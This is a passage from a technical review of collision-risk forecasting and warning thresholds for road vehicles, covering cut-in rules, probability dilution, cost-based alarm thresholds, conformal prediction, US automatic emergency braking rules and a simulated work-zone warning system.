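where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed. The TTC counts from the moment when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The rule applies only if that vehicle is slower and keeps its speed, and if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s by then. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a list of amendments as of December 2025, describes four later supplements, and none of the descriptions mentions cut-ins.

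At a closing speed of 5 m/s the limit is 0.77 s, almost a second less than a human driver needs. Part of the difference arises because the limit is measured from a point after the other vehicle has visibly begun to move. A system that uses the whole 0.72 s has 1.07 s between the first visible movement and the start of braking. The regulation's guidance includes a model of a careful human driver, who takes 0.4 s to judge the risk, another 0.75 s to begin braking and 0.6 s more to reach a deceleration of 7.6 m/s². This gives a lead time of about 1.8 s at a closing speed of 5 m/s and 3.1 s at 25 m/s, close to the results above.

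If B moves towards A's lane at 1 m/s, its tyre has to travel about 1.1 m to be 0.3 m past the marking. By then A is 4.5 m behind, with a TTC of 0.9 s. An automated A would have to avoid the collision, although the careful driver in the guidance couldn't. That driver starts to brake 1.5 s after B begins to move, when the gap is 2.4 m, but needs 3.0 m to avoid a collision.

If B moves at only 0.8 m/s, the TTC at the marking is 0.6 s and the rule no longer applies, although the regulation's general duty to avoid foreseeable and preventable collisions still does. A slower cut-in can fall outside the rule because A has more time to catch up before the TTC is measured.

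Starting at the lane marking is much too late for warning a human driver. A's driver needs 1.7 s of warning and B's first movement comes 2.0 s before contact, so the warning must arrive within 0.3 s of that movement. B travels 0.3 m sideways in that time, and under the regulation's guidance, anything up to 0.375 m from the middle of the lane counts as ordinary wandering. At this distance and closing speed, the system has to forecast the lane change, because waiting until it is unmistakable leaves too little time to warn the driver.

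### How fast the error grows

Ning and colleagues measured how the error of eight forecasting models grows with the horizon. They trained them on the highD motorway recordings and on SHRP2, which here consists mostly of driving on urban streets. The figures below are root-mean-square errors in metres for the most probable mode. This measure gives large errors extra weight. CS-LSTM and HLTP are two of the models they compared with their own.

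| Horizon (s) | Ning and colleagues' model, motorway | CS-LSTM, motorway | HLTP, urban streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 2.55 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 2.07 | 4.61 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 3.20 | 8.47 |

The motorway errors were roughly 8 to 17 times larger at five seconds than at one, depending on the model. One would expect such growth when drivers change speed unexpectedly. If a driver brakes at 1 m/s², a constant-velocity forecast is off by 0.5 m after one second and 12.5 m after five, because the error grows with the square of the time. A good network predicts only some of the braking.

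The type of road affects prediction error at least as much as the horizon does, so a horizon that is sensible on a motorway may be far too long for a city street. At 3.4 s, the lead time for the stationary queue, the best motorway error is about 0.3 m, while the urban error is more than 3 m.

But the motorway averages come mostly from uneventful driving. Ning and colleagues label 0.16% of the motorway samples as heading for a collision within five seconds. In those samples, the best of the six modes ended an average of 0.62 m from the car's actual position, compared with 0.37 m in the samples without a collision. They also show a lane change in which the other models predicted that the car would go straight or drift only slightly. A forecast that makes that mistake about B is wrong by a whole lane, even if the model's average error is small.

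#### The two-second limit for TTC

In 2024, Chen and co-workers tested conflict measures on vehicle trajectories recorded before crashes. *HERMES* cites their evaluation and reports that time-to-collision (TTC) performed worse once the prediction horizon exceeded about two seconds.

One likely reason is that an error in the closing speed changes the TTC more when contact is further away. If A's measured closing speed is wrong by 1 m/s in either direction, a true TTC of 2.0 s comes out between 1.7 and 2.5 s, and a true TTC of 4.0 s comes out between 3.3 and 5.0 s. Drivers also have more time before a later contact to do something the calculation didn't assume.

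A two-second limit would be just enough for A and B but too short for the queue, so it would be a mistake to use it everywhere. The same error of 1 m/s matters much less at a high closing speed. For the car approaching the queue at 25 m/s, it would change a TTC of 3.4 s to between about 3.3 and 3.5 s. TTC is therefore least sensitive to speed errors for the drivers who need the longest lead time, provided that the sensors have a range of at least 85 m.

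### When more uncertainty lowers the probability

A collision probability includes the forecast's spread, so it might seem to cope with long horizons by itself. In fact it can behave very oddly there. Suppose a forecast has two cars passing with their centres 4 m apart. Each car is 2 m wide, so they touch if the distance between centres is less than 2 m. If the error follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of contact is

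$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{6}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The last column of this table gives the probability for a forecast in which the two cars meet head-on, with no offset at all:

| Standard deviation (m) | Forecast to pass 4 m off centre | Forecast to meet exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 95% |
| 2 | 16% | 68% |
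| 4 | 24% | 38% |
| 10 | 15% | 16% |
| 20 | 8% | 8% |

At first, widening the spread puts more of the bell curve inside the 4 m strip where the cars would touch. Beyond a standard deviation of about 3.8 m, the curve flattens so much that the strip holds less of it and the collision probability falls, an effect called probability dilution. A collision probability of about 15% can therefore come from a fairly good forecast of a near miss or from a forecast that contains almost no information.

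A 10 m spread in predicted position is implausible sideways on a motorway, where lanes keep cars in place, but plausible lengthwise, since HLTP's urban error at five seconds was already 8.5 m. For two cars on crossing paths, an error that large is the difference between predicting a collision and predicting that they miss each other by half a second.

Dilution applies only partly to two cars in the same lane. The probability that they overlap at one chosen moment still falls as their predicted positions spread out, but the probability that they collide at any time up to the horizon doesn't approach zero, because one car can't pass through the other. Every predicted future in which the rear car would end up in front therefore counts as a collision, and when the spread is very wide, that is about half of them.

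Eggert and Puphal (2023) describe the same effect in *Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support*. They let the variance of each car's predicted position grow in proportion to time, then multiply the two cars' bell curves to get a collision score. Even if both cars are predicted to reach exactly the same spot, the score is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the time, so a collision four seconds away scores about half as much as one a second away.

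Giving less weight to dangers further in the future can be reasonable, as with the escape rate in the Honda method. The reduction should depend on how often drivers avoid such dangers, not on how uncertain the forecast is.

### False confidence

Engineers who track satellites have argued about dilution for years, because they must decide whether to move a satellite out of the way of another object. In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) consider dilution a symptom of a more serious problem. If the uncertainty in the distance between two satellites is ten times their combined radius, the calculation always gives at least 99.5% confidence that they will miss each other, even when they are on a collision course. Ratios above ten are normal in this field.

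Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point. A NASA team treats any collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that this threshold would detect 91.2% of impending head-on collisions at a ratio of 10, 64.8% at 20, and none at ratios above about 34. No single threshold gives a consistent detection rate, because the rate depends on the quality of the data.

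In the example of the two cars, too, the collision probability can't exceed 16% when the standard deviation is 10 m, so a system with a 20% threshold would never warn.

Balch and colleagues also prove that whenever someone uses an ordinary continuous probability distribution to describe what they know about a fixed quantity, some false statement about that quantity will almost certainly receive a high probability. Their proof uses a region around the true value so small that the distribution can hardly put any probability in it. The statement that the value lies outside that region is false, but it gets nearly all the probability.

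The theorem alone shouldn't worry a car maker much, since the tiny region it concerns may not matter to anyone. Balch and colleagues say that whether the affected statement matters must be checked in each case. It does matter for satellites, because the region in which they collide is tiny compared with the uncertainty. The difference is smaller for cars. Contact in the example needs an error of 2 m, and the motorway errors at five seconds are around 1 to 3.5 m. On urban streets, the ratio of uncertainty to the size of the collision region is about 4 at five seconds, and dilution is already substantial at that ratio.

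One proposed remedy is to draw an uncertainty region around each forecast position and act whenever the regions overlap, so that more uncertainty never cancels an alarm. On a road, however, if the standard deviation were 10 m, a region of two standard deviations would produce a warning about every car forecast to pass within 22 m. That is tolerable for an operator who reviews one close approach days ahead, but not for a driver in traffic.

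#### When dilution is correct

Balch and colleagues accept that dilution makes sense if the spread is real variation in the motion. They imagine a satellite that is on a collision course and has a thruster that fires in a random direction. The more the strength of the thrust varies, the more likely the satellite is to be pushed clear, so a wider spread does make a collision less likely.

A driver's choices are arguably variation of this kind. If B's forecast is spread out because drivers in B's position do many different things, fewer of them will end up at any one spot. A collision probability of 15% would then be correct in the sense that about 15 of 100 such encounters would end in contact if A did nothing. A blurred camera image can also spread out the forecast, but it doesn't change where B is, so it doesn't make A any safer.

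Most forecasts combine real variation in what drivers do with uncertainty from lack of knowledge. A bell curve with one spread per time step, like those of Ning and colleagues, doesn't separate driver behaviour from measurement error and the model's limitations. Any part of the spread that a better sensor or more training data would remove comes from lack of knowledge. If that part lowers the calculated collision probability, the lower figure is falsely reassuring. Giving each possible manoeuvre its own curve can also reduce the spread, because "merges now" and "stays in lane" can each have a narrow curve, whereas a single bell curve has to cover both lanes.

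Even when the spread in predicted trajectories reflects real uncertainty, a fixed warning threshold can miss collisions. Suppose a system predicts a 15% chance of collision in a set of encounters, and 15% of them do end in collision. If the system warns only above 20%, it will miss all of those collisions. A fixed threshold tends to miss more at longer horizons, where the spread is wider. The designer has to either lower the threshold for distant dangers and accept more false alarms, or wait for a better forecast and lose lead time.

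### What perfect forecasts would be worth

*Prediction Horizon Requirements for Automated Driving* (Muñoz Sánchez, van der Ploeg and colleagues, 2024) examines how long the horizon should be if forecasts had no errors. The study simulated an automated car on an urban road with a pedestrian crossing from the right. The car's planner received the pedestrian's true future path over horizons from 0 to 20 s. The simulations combined three car speeds, 22 horizons and 100 walking speeds, for a total of 6,600 runs.

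| Car speed (km/h) | Shortest horizon with no collisions (s) | Horizon with the least delay (s) | Horizon with the most comfortable braking (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.8 | 8 | 10 |
| 40 | 1.2 | 7 | 15 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 8 | 15 |

The 1.6 s agrees well with the lead-time formula. Stopping from 50 km/h at 6 m/s² accounts for 1.2 s, which leaves 0.4 s for the system to respond, about as much as the United Nations rule allows for a cut-in. But the 1.6 s applies to a car that brakes by itself, and a human driver with a reaction time of 1.3 s would need 2.5 s.

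At 50 km/h, a horizon of 1.8 s was just long enough to prevent collisions, but the pedestrian added 17.5% to the car's travel time, compared with 9.8% for a horizon of 8 s. Presumably the car had to brake hard when the pedestrian came within the shorter horizon, whereas the longer one let it slow down early and gently.

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues recommend predicting 11.8 s ahead as a general guideline for cars that meet crossing pedestrians. This figure is an equally weighted compromise between comfort and travel time, so it depends on what the passengers want. With other weights, the same method gives 7.9 s for a driverless food delivery and 14.8 s for a taxi passenger in no hurry. Comfort and travel time are weak reasons to warn a human driver earlier. A covers 295 m in 11.8 s, and a warning about something that far away would mostly annoy its driver.

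The study's main limitation is that it used perfect forecasts. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues point out that the best horizon will change if prediction accuracy falls quickly with time, as it does in every column of the error table above. They also tested only one planner and only crossing pedestrians, who didn't react to the car. With a 20 s horizon, the planner updated its path fewer than ten times a second, and the car's acceleration began to oscillate. The comfort results beyond about 10 s therefore partly reflect the computer's speed.

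#### Horizons inherited from datasets

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues found that developers tend to choose whatever prediction horizon their dataset's recordings allow, or whatever earlier work on the same dataset used, because this makes results easy to compare. The usual maximum is 3 s for the first Argoverse dataset, 5 s for highD, 6 s for Argoverse 2 and 8 s for Waymo's.

None of these horizons is based on how much time a driver needs. A model that predicts 3 s ahead falls short of the 3.4 s needed for the stationary queue, even before any delay is added, and the 2-second horizon of the reachable-set method leaves A's driver 0.3 s to spare. A longer maximum horizon doesn't guarantee enough time either, because a model can output positions up to 8 s ahead that are too inaccurate to use.

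### Reporting risk at several horizons

A system can report the collision risk at several horizons instead of choosing one, so that later stages can use the horizon that suits each response. In the earlier example with three futures, the collision probability of 0.30 combines contact after 1.1 s, which is too soon for A's driver to react, with contact after 2.0 s, which an immediate warning could still prevent. Reported separately, the probability is 0.10 for a 1.5 s horizon and 0.30 for a 3 s horizon, and the system can use the first to decide whether to brake automatically.

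Eggert and Puphal add up the risk over the whole future, much as the Honda method does. In their tests on real car-following and intersection scenarios, this detected crashes earlier than both a time-based measure and the bell-curve score, and it raised fewer false alarms. The method produces a single number, so a system that needs to distinguish near dangers from distant ones has to keep the intermediate values.

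Ning and colleagues' network first makes rough forecasts of where every vehicle will be after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 s. It compares these positions with 100 typical paths for the vehicle of interest and calculates a risk for each path at each horizon, based on either the distance between the vehicles or the distance and time to their closest approach. The network then learns how much weight to give each horizon, using the risk at 1 s as its reference because that is the most reliable. Each forecast takes 13 ms on a powerful graphics card.

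The learned weights shifted towards the five-second risk in recordings of crashes and towards the one-second risk in safe driving. Ning and colleagues suggest that drivers likewise rely on reflexes in normal traffic and look further ahead when a situation becomes dangerous. That is plausible, but the network learned the weights to forecast paths accurately, so they show which horizons help with forecasting, not where drivers direct their attention. The network uses the risk only to improve its forecast, and nobody has yet tested its risk values as an alarm.

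How much the extra horizons helped depended on how accurate the rough forecasts were. On the SHRP2 data, the best predicted trajectory ended 2.51 m from the vehicle's true position after five seconds when the network used no future risk, and 2.36 m away when it used the learned version. When Ning and colleagues instead calculated the risk from constant-velocity positions, the error rose to 2.56 m, slightly worse than with no future risk. The error fell to 2.16 m when they used the vehicles' true future positions, which no real system has.

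## From a score to an alarm

Whether a 10% collision probability should trigger a warning depends on how bad an unnecessary warning is compared with a missed collision. In *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*, Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017) assign a penalty to each error and derive the warning threshold from the two penalties.

### A threshold from two costs

Let $p$ be the probability that two vehicles will collide within the prediction horizon if nobody acts. Let $R_{FN}$ be the cost of a missed collision and $R_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm. Without a warning, the expected cost is $p\,R_{FN}$. With a warning, it is $(1-p)\,R_{FP}$. Warning is therefore cheaper when

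$$p>\frac{R_{FP}}{R_{FN}+R_{FP}}$$

If a missed collision is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If it is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is about 1%.

In the earlier forecast with three modes for B, the collision probability was 10.1%, so A's driver would get a warning at a cost ratio of ten to one. When the model gave "moves over now" a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.15, the collision probability fell to about 4%, and the driver would get no warning. The cost rule sets an exact threshold, but it can't correct an inaccurate mode probability.

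A 9% threshold also means accepting many false alarms. About ten of every eleven encounters at the threshold would end without a collision even if nobody reacted.

The rule assumes that a correct warning always prevents the crash. If it does so only with probability $q$, the threshold becomes $R_{FP}/(R_{FP}+q\,R_{FN})$, which is 17% for $q=0.5$ and $R_{FN}/R_{FP}=10$. A warning that comes too late for most drivers to use therefore needs a higher collision probability to justify it.

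Motro and colleagues also measured how well the best possible alarm performs. They simulated two cars at a left turn across oncoming traffic, choosing starts that would bring the cars close together, and ran a thousand simulations for each horizon. For each start they sampled 20,000 futures, which is far too slow to run in a car but gives a nearly exact collision probability.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Horizon (s) | Collisions missed | Safe cases with a false alarm |
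|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 13.5% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 22.1% | 17.4% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.8% | 19.2% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8% | 56.1% |

These errors remain even though the alarm uses the correct probability, because the cars' later motion is partly random. Changing the threshold can reduce one type of error only by increasing the other.

Alarms perform much worse when they ignore the uncertainty in the predictions. At the longer horizon, when a missed collision counts as much as ten false alarms, the best alarm had an average loss equivalent to 0.32 false alarms per case. An alarm based only on each car's expected position added 0.26 to that loss, while one based on 100 sampled futures added 0.006. When a missed collision counts as much as a hundred false alarms, the expected-position alarm's loss was almost nine times that of the best alarm.

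### Thresholds of 20% and 40%

Published systems use much higher thresholds than 9%. *Visual Area of Interests based Multimodal Trajectory Prediction for Probabilistic Risk* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses 40%. Its system tracks the driver's eyes to predict a turn before the driver steers, and warns if the car is likely to hit a pedestrian. In a five-minute simulated drive with 21 turns, it detected all 16 collisions and raised no false alarms. When a simple motion model replaced the prediction network, with the same threshold, the system still detected all 16 but raised ten false alarms. The drive is too short to establish a false-alarm rate, but the comparison suggests that the forecast matters at least as much as the threshold.

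Wang and colleagues judged their reachable-set method by when its collision probability passed 20%, and used a threshold of 5% in their follow-up. If all these numbers were true collision probabilities, then under the cost rule a 40% threshold would mean that a missed collision is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, a 20% threshold that it is 4 times as bad, and a 5% threshold that it is 19 times as bad. The designers are unlikely to disagree that much about how bad a missed collision is, so the numbers are probably not all true collision probabilities.

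The numbers differ mainly because they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues take the highest overlap probability at any single time step, and only for the driver's most likely manoeuvre. Wang and colleagues combine all the time steps with the product formula. In the earlier example with three futures, the highest overlap probability was 0.20 and the product formula could give 0.42, so a 40% threshold would trigger a warning only with the product formula.

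Other scores differ even more in what they measure. RiskMonitor's score concerns coming within 1 m, while the Delft team's threshold of 0.5 applies to how unusual a gap is. Comparing any of these scores would require collecting many cases with a given score and counting how many ended in a collision. This is hard in real traffic because drivers usually react before the outcome is known.

### When real conflicts are rare

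When real conflicts are rare, a detector with error rates that would look respectable in a research paper can still give mostly false alarms. Suppose one interaction in 10,000 is a real conflict, and a detector catches 95% of the real conflicts and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless interactions. In a million interactions there are 100 real conflicts, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 49,995 harmless interactions, so only about one alarm in 500 corresponds to a real conflict.

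For a hit rate $h$, a false-positive rate $f$ and a share $\pi$ of real conflicts, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{h\pi}{h\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

Catching more conflicts hardly changes this. Even a detector that missed nothing would be right in only one alarm in 501. Lowering the false-positive rate helps far more:

| False-positive rate | Alarms for each real conflict caught |
|---|---|
| 5% | 527 |
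| 1% | 106 |
| 0.1% | 11.5 |
| 0.01% | 2.1 |

This is consistent with the cost rule. Under that rule, at least one alarm in eleven should be real at a 9% threshold, but only if the probability is correct for ordinary traffic. Many scores come from training data full of dangerous events. If half the training cases were conflicts, a score of 50% means even odds in that data. In traffic with one conflict in 10,000 interactions, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.01%. The score would have to be about 99.9% for the real probability to reach 9%.

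### Waiting for confirmation

A system that checks a pair of vehicles ten times a second has 50 chances to raise a false alarm in a five-second encounter. If each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false detection, the chance of at least one is 4.9%. Many systems therefore warn only after several detections in a row. Zhang and colleagues require three, which would make false alarms almost impossible under the same assumption.

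Successive checks aren't independent, however. *Edge-assisted ML-aided Uncertainty-aware Vehicle Collision Avoidance at Urban Intersections* (Selvaraj, Vitale and colleagues, 2024) proposes a roadside system that also waits for three detections. It bases each forecast on 30 past positions, 29 of which were already used in the previous forecast. If the model wrongly predicts that a car will go straight on, it will probably make the same mistake a tenth of a second later. If a false detection has a 90% chance of repeating at each check, requiring three in a row removes only 19% of the false alarms. The rule works well against brief sensor errors but poorly against mistaken forecasts of what a driver will do.

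Waiting also uses up lead time. Three checks at ten per second take 0.2 s from first to last, which is most of the 0.3 s that A's driver would have to spare if B were already in A's lane. Requiring at least two detections out of three is a compromise. If each check independently detects a real conflict 90% of the time, this rule detects 97% of real conflicts, compared with 73% if all three checks must agree.

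### An intersection system that learns from uncertainty

Selvaraj and colleagues run their software on a computer close to a mobile-phone mast, which receives position messages from every vehicle near the intersection. One recurrent network forecasts each vehicle's position up to 3 s ahead. Two more networks estimate a range for each coordinate that should contain the true value 80% of the time.

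The forecasts and ranges go to a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on whether two vehicles are on a collision course. One of its most important inputs is the expected squared distance between the vehicles:

$$E[d^2]=\lVert\hat y_i-\hat y_k\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_i+\Sigma_k)$$

Here $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_k$ are the forecast positions, and the last term is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. If the forecasts are 5 m apart and every coordinate has a standard deviation of 2 m, the result is 25 + 16 = 41 m², whose square root is 6.4 m. On its own, this input would make an uncertain forecast look safer, much as probability dilution does. The forest also receives the widths of the ranges, so it can learn that a wide range at a certain spot has often preceded a crash.

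The tests of the system used simulated morning traffic at one intersection in Luxembourg and one in Monaco. The distance rule in the table uses the same forecasts but warns as soon as two forecast positions are closer than a fixed limit, 4.87 m in Luxembourg and 3.51 m in Monaco. The polynomial method is an older system that extrapolates each vehicle's current speed and acceleration.

| Method | False alarms, Luxembourg | Missed, Luxembourg | False alarms, Monaco | Missed, Monaco |
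|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 30 | 0 of 39 | 34 | 0 of 51 |
| Distance rule | 18 | 0 of 39 | 24 | 2 of 51 |
| Polynomial method | 186 | 1 of 39 | 419 | 2 of 51 |

The better forecasts account for most of the drop in false alarms, since the distance rule uses them too. Selvaraj and colleagues expected the uncertainty estimates to reduce false alarms further, but the forest produced more false alarms than the distance rule in both cities, even though it required three detections before raising an alarm.

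Some of these alarms were probably justified. In Luxembourg, four of the alarms involved vehicles that never came within 15 m of each other, and in three of those cases a simulated driver had braked to avoid a crash. These alarms count as false only because no collision followed.

The clearer benefit is earlier warning. The forest's median time between alarm and collision was 61% longer than the distance rule's. In Luxembourg, the distance rule's shortest warning was 1.2 s, while the forest detected every collision at least 2 s ahead. But the median may overstate the forest's advantage. One of its alarms came 8.8 s before a collision, although the forecasts reach only 3 s ahead, so the system can't have forecast that collision. In another case, two queued vehicles set off towards each other, braked, and collided when they set off again, at least 20 s after the first alarm. That alarm was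 reasonable, but the long interval is a poor measure of how early the system predicted the eventual collision.

To find out whether drivers could have stopped, the researchers added 0.4 s for the car to process the message and an average of 0.68 s for the driver to react. With these delays, human drivers would have avoided all but one collision at each intersection, and in those remaining collisions a vehicle had braked suddenly. The calculation assumes that every driver obeys every alarm, and its average reaction time is about half the 1.3 s used for A's driver.

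The false-alarm rate was low, at about 0.07% of vehicle pairs in Luxembourg and 0.05% in Monaco, and more than half of the alarms were right. That share depends on how often vehicles collide, and about one pair in 1,200 collided in the Luxembourg test. If one pair in 10,000 collided, the same error rates would mean that only about one alarm in eight was right, and real collisions are surely much rarer than that.

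### Thresholds that adapt to the situation

A fixed threshold can be too sensitive in dense traffic and not sensitive enough on an empty road. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning*, replace it with one that follows recent conditions. Their risk score $R$ combines the forecast distance and TTC with the vehicles' relative speed and acceleration and the curvature of the road. The system warns when

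$$R(t)>\mu_R(t)+\lambda\,\sigma_R(t)$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the score over the last 50 time steps, or 5 s. A value of 2.2 for $\lambda$ worked best.

The reported F1 score was 0.912. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of dangerous cases the system catches. With the same forecasts but a fixed threshold, F1 fell to 0.768. The false-positive rate was 8.2% and the average lead time was 2.8 s. In motorway merging, F1 was 0.93, compared with 0.78 for an improved form of time-to-collision (TTC).

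The reported precision of 92.8% and false-positive rate of 8.2% are possible together only if slightly more than half of the test cases were dangerous. If one interaction in 10,000 were a conflict, only about one alarm in 900 would be correct. The reported miss rate of 6.8% is also inconsistent with the recall of 89.6%, which means that the system missed 10.4% of dangerous cases.

The forecast covers only the next 1.2 s, so it can't include a collision that is 2.8 s away when the warning sounds. The warning must depend on present speeds and accelerations, or on extending the forecast beyond its end. Removing parts of the forecasting network raised its position error by 11% to 34%, yet the F1 score stayed at exactly 0.912. Either the alarm hardly depends on the forecast's accuracy, or the researchers didn't measure the F1 score again for those versions.

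The threshold formula can miss a steady rise in risk. If the risk rises in a straight line for 5 s, the current score is always 1.68 standard deviations above the mean of the window, so with $\lambda$ at 2.2 the system never warns, however high the score gets. A sudden jump sets off the alarm, but a car that drifts steadily closer may not. If the risk stays high for 5 s without changing, the threshold rises to equal the score. In calm traffic, the threshold may be so low that a small fluctuation triggers an unnecessary warning.

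It would be safer to adapt the threshold to something that changes how harmful a missed or false warning would be. If a camera shows that A's driver is looking away from the road, a missed warning is more likely to lead to a crash, so there is good reason to lower the threshold. Heavy traffic over the last five seconds is a much weaker reason to raise it. A fixed upper limit would also prevent a long dangerous episode from raising the threshold so high that it no longer triggers a warning.

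### Guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin with a known failure rate. Hu and colleagues apply it to predicted positions. Their network estimates a lower and an upper limit for each position. On a separate set of recordings, they measure how far the true positions fall outside these limits, then widen all the limits by a high percentile of those distances. When they aimed for 90% coverage, the widened limits contained 91.3% of the true positions, compared with 87.5% before widening.

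This guarantee applies to each car's predicted position, not to the warnings based on it. If two cars each have a 90% range and their errors are independent, both ranges contain the cars' true positions only 81% of the time. The errors may also be concentrated in sudden lane changes, when correct warnings matter most.

One can apply the same idea directly to missed conflicts. The steps are as follows:

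1. Collect $n$ real conflicts, and record each one's risk score at the last moment when a warning would still have been useful.
2. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, and round $\alpha(n+1)$ down to a whole number $k$.
3. Warn whenever the score is at least as high as the $k$-th lowest score in the collection.

With 99 conflicts and a miss rate of 5%, $k$ is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. A new conflict is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest five places, so the probability of a miss is 5%. This result does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the forecasting model.

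The guarantee holds only if new conflicts resemble the recorded ones, so a threshold based on intersections may not achieve the same miss rate at a taper. Even when the average miss rate is 5%, the rate can be much higher for lorries or at night. With fewer than 19 recorded conflicts, $k$ is zero, and the only way to guarantee a 5% miss rate is to warn every time.

The method also doesn't limit false alarms. If the score is poor, the threshold that catches 95% of conflicts may also flag half of all ordinary traffic. A second threshold, set from harmless interactions, could limit false alarms, but a poor score can't meet both limits at once.

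### Two stages and the driver's response

A system can respond to a possible conflict in stages, starting with a light or a sound and braking only if the danger grows. The cost rule gives each stage its own threshold. Suppose a missed collision costs 100 units, an unnecessary light costs 1 and unnecessary hard braking costs 25, since a car behind might run into the braking car. The light should then come on at a collision probability of about 1%, and the brakes at 20%. In the example with three futures, the 0.30 probability of a collision within 3 s would turn on the light, but the 0.10 probability within 1.5 s wouldn't yet trigger the brakes.

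Automatic braking also allows the warning to be less sensitive. If braking would prevent four fifths of the harm from a missed warning, a miss that was as bad as ten false alarms is now only as bad as two. The best threshold for warning the driver rises from a 9% probability of collision to 33%, so the driver gets fewer false alarms.

Drivers who hear mostly false alarms may react more slowly to the next warning or switch the system off. A detector that catches 95% of conflicts helps in only 48% of them if the driver acts on half of its warnings, while one that catches 80% helps in 72% if the driver acts on 90%. A designer therefore can't justify an extremely low warning threshold just by pointing out that a crash is thousands of times worse than a beep.

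Owner complaints give only a rough idea of how often production vehicles make such mistakes. Land Line's *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles* describes an investigation by NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, into Freightliner Cascadia lorries that braked for no apparent reason. The investigation covered about 250,000 lorries from model years 2017 to 2022, and NHTSA had 18 complaints of braking without a real obstacle when it began. That is about one complaint for every 14,000 lorries, but many drivers never file one, so the true rate could be much higher. Complaints also don't show how drivers respond to the next alarm.

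### The American braking rule

US law requires both stages. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a 2021 infrastructure law ordered a standard requiring all new passenger vehicles to alert the driver when a collision is imminent and brake if the driver doesn't. NHTSA issued the final rule in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127. The systems must work at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) and avoid vehicles ahead and pedestrians in a series of tests.

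On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to give large carmakers until September 2031, instead of September 2029, to comply with its automatic emergency braking mandate. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposed extension to technology that "has not progressed as much as expected" and to preliminary tests in which cars from model year 2025 didn't consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. The regulator also asked for data on false braking and on the dangers of unexpected braking.

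Collision warnings are harder to get right at high speed, partly because drivers need them earlier. At 90 mph, a driver approaching a stationary car needs a warning about 4.6 s ahead, when the car is still about 187 m away. Measurements are less certain at that distance, so a carmaker that lowers the warning threshold to pass the tests may get more false braking.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, calls the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). It says that the industry already had more than five years, that 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking, and that the regulator's own estimate is that the rule will save hundreds of lives a year. A week later, IIHS, an American crash-testing institute, announced in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*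 (2026) that 20 manufacturers had fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit the technology to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes).

Neither figure shows that the cars could pass the new tests, since having automatic braking is much easier than meeting a demanding standard. The regulator's test results are a fair reason to doubt that all carmakers would be ready in 2029, but they don't explain why every carmaker needs two more years. The case for avoiding false braking rests on data that the regulator is still collecting. With the delay, cars sold between 2029 and 2031 could fall short of the standard and stay on the road for many years.

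## A work-zone warning system, step by step

Zhao and seven co-authors, including first author Minhaj Uddin Ahmad of the University of Alabama, simulated a roadside warning system for motorway work zones. The system forecasts the paths of all vehicles near a lane closure and warns two drivers if their forecast paths come too close. It covers every step from sensing to alarm, and its warning rule is simple enough to check by hand.

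### The simulated lane closure

The team designed a motorway with a lane closure, following American guidelines for the taper and the lower speed limit. They ran traffic through it using two linked simulators. SUMO, which is open-source, controls how vehicles speed up, slow down and change lanes. CARLA, which Behera and colleagues also used for their lorry tests, adds a three-dimensional scene and simulates roadside lidar, radar and cameras.

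SUMO's standard lane-change model moves a vehicle into the next lane instantly, so a merging car would seem to jump 3.6 m sideways. A forecasting model can't learn to recognise the start of a merge from such jumps, so the team switched to a model that divides lanes into strips 0.25 m wide and lets vehicles cross them gradually. The new model's settings include how small a gap a driver will accept and how quickly a driver who can't change lanes becomes impatient.

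The team recorded 20,000 seconds of traffic (about five and a half hours) and cut it into 5,000 scenes of 4 seconds each. There were 18 to 22 vehicles on the road at any moment, and the data include each one's position, speed, heading and size every tenth of a second.

Each 4-second scene has to include both the past motion that the model receives and the future motion it should predict, so the prediction horizon must be shorter than the 4 seconds the team describe. They copied the format of INTERACTION, a collection of recorded traffic whose scenes normally split into 1 s of past and 3 s of future. If they kept that split, the horizon is 3 s, slightly less than the 3.4 s that a driver needs when approaching a stationary queue at 25 m/s, and queues are common at lane closures.

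### Six futures for the whole scene

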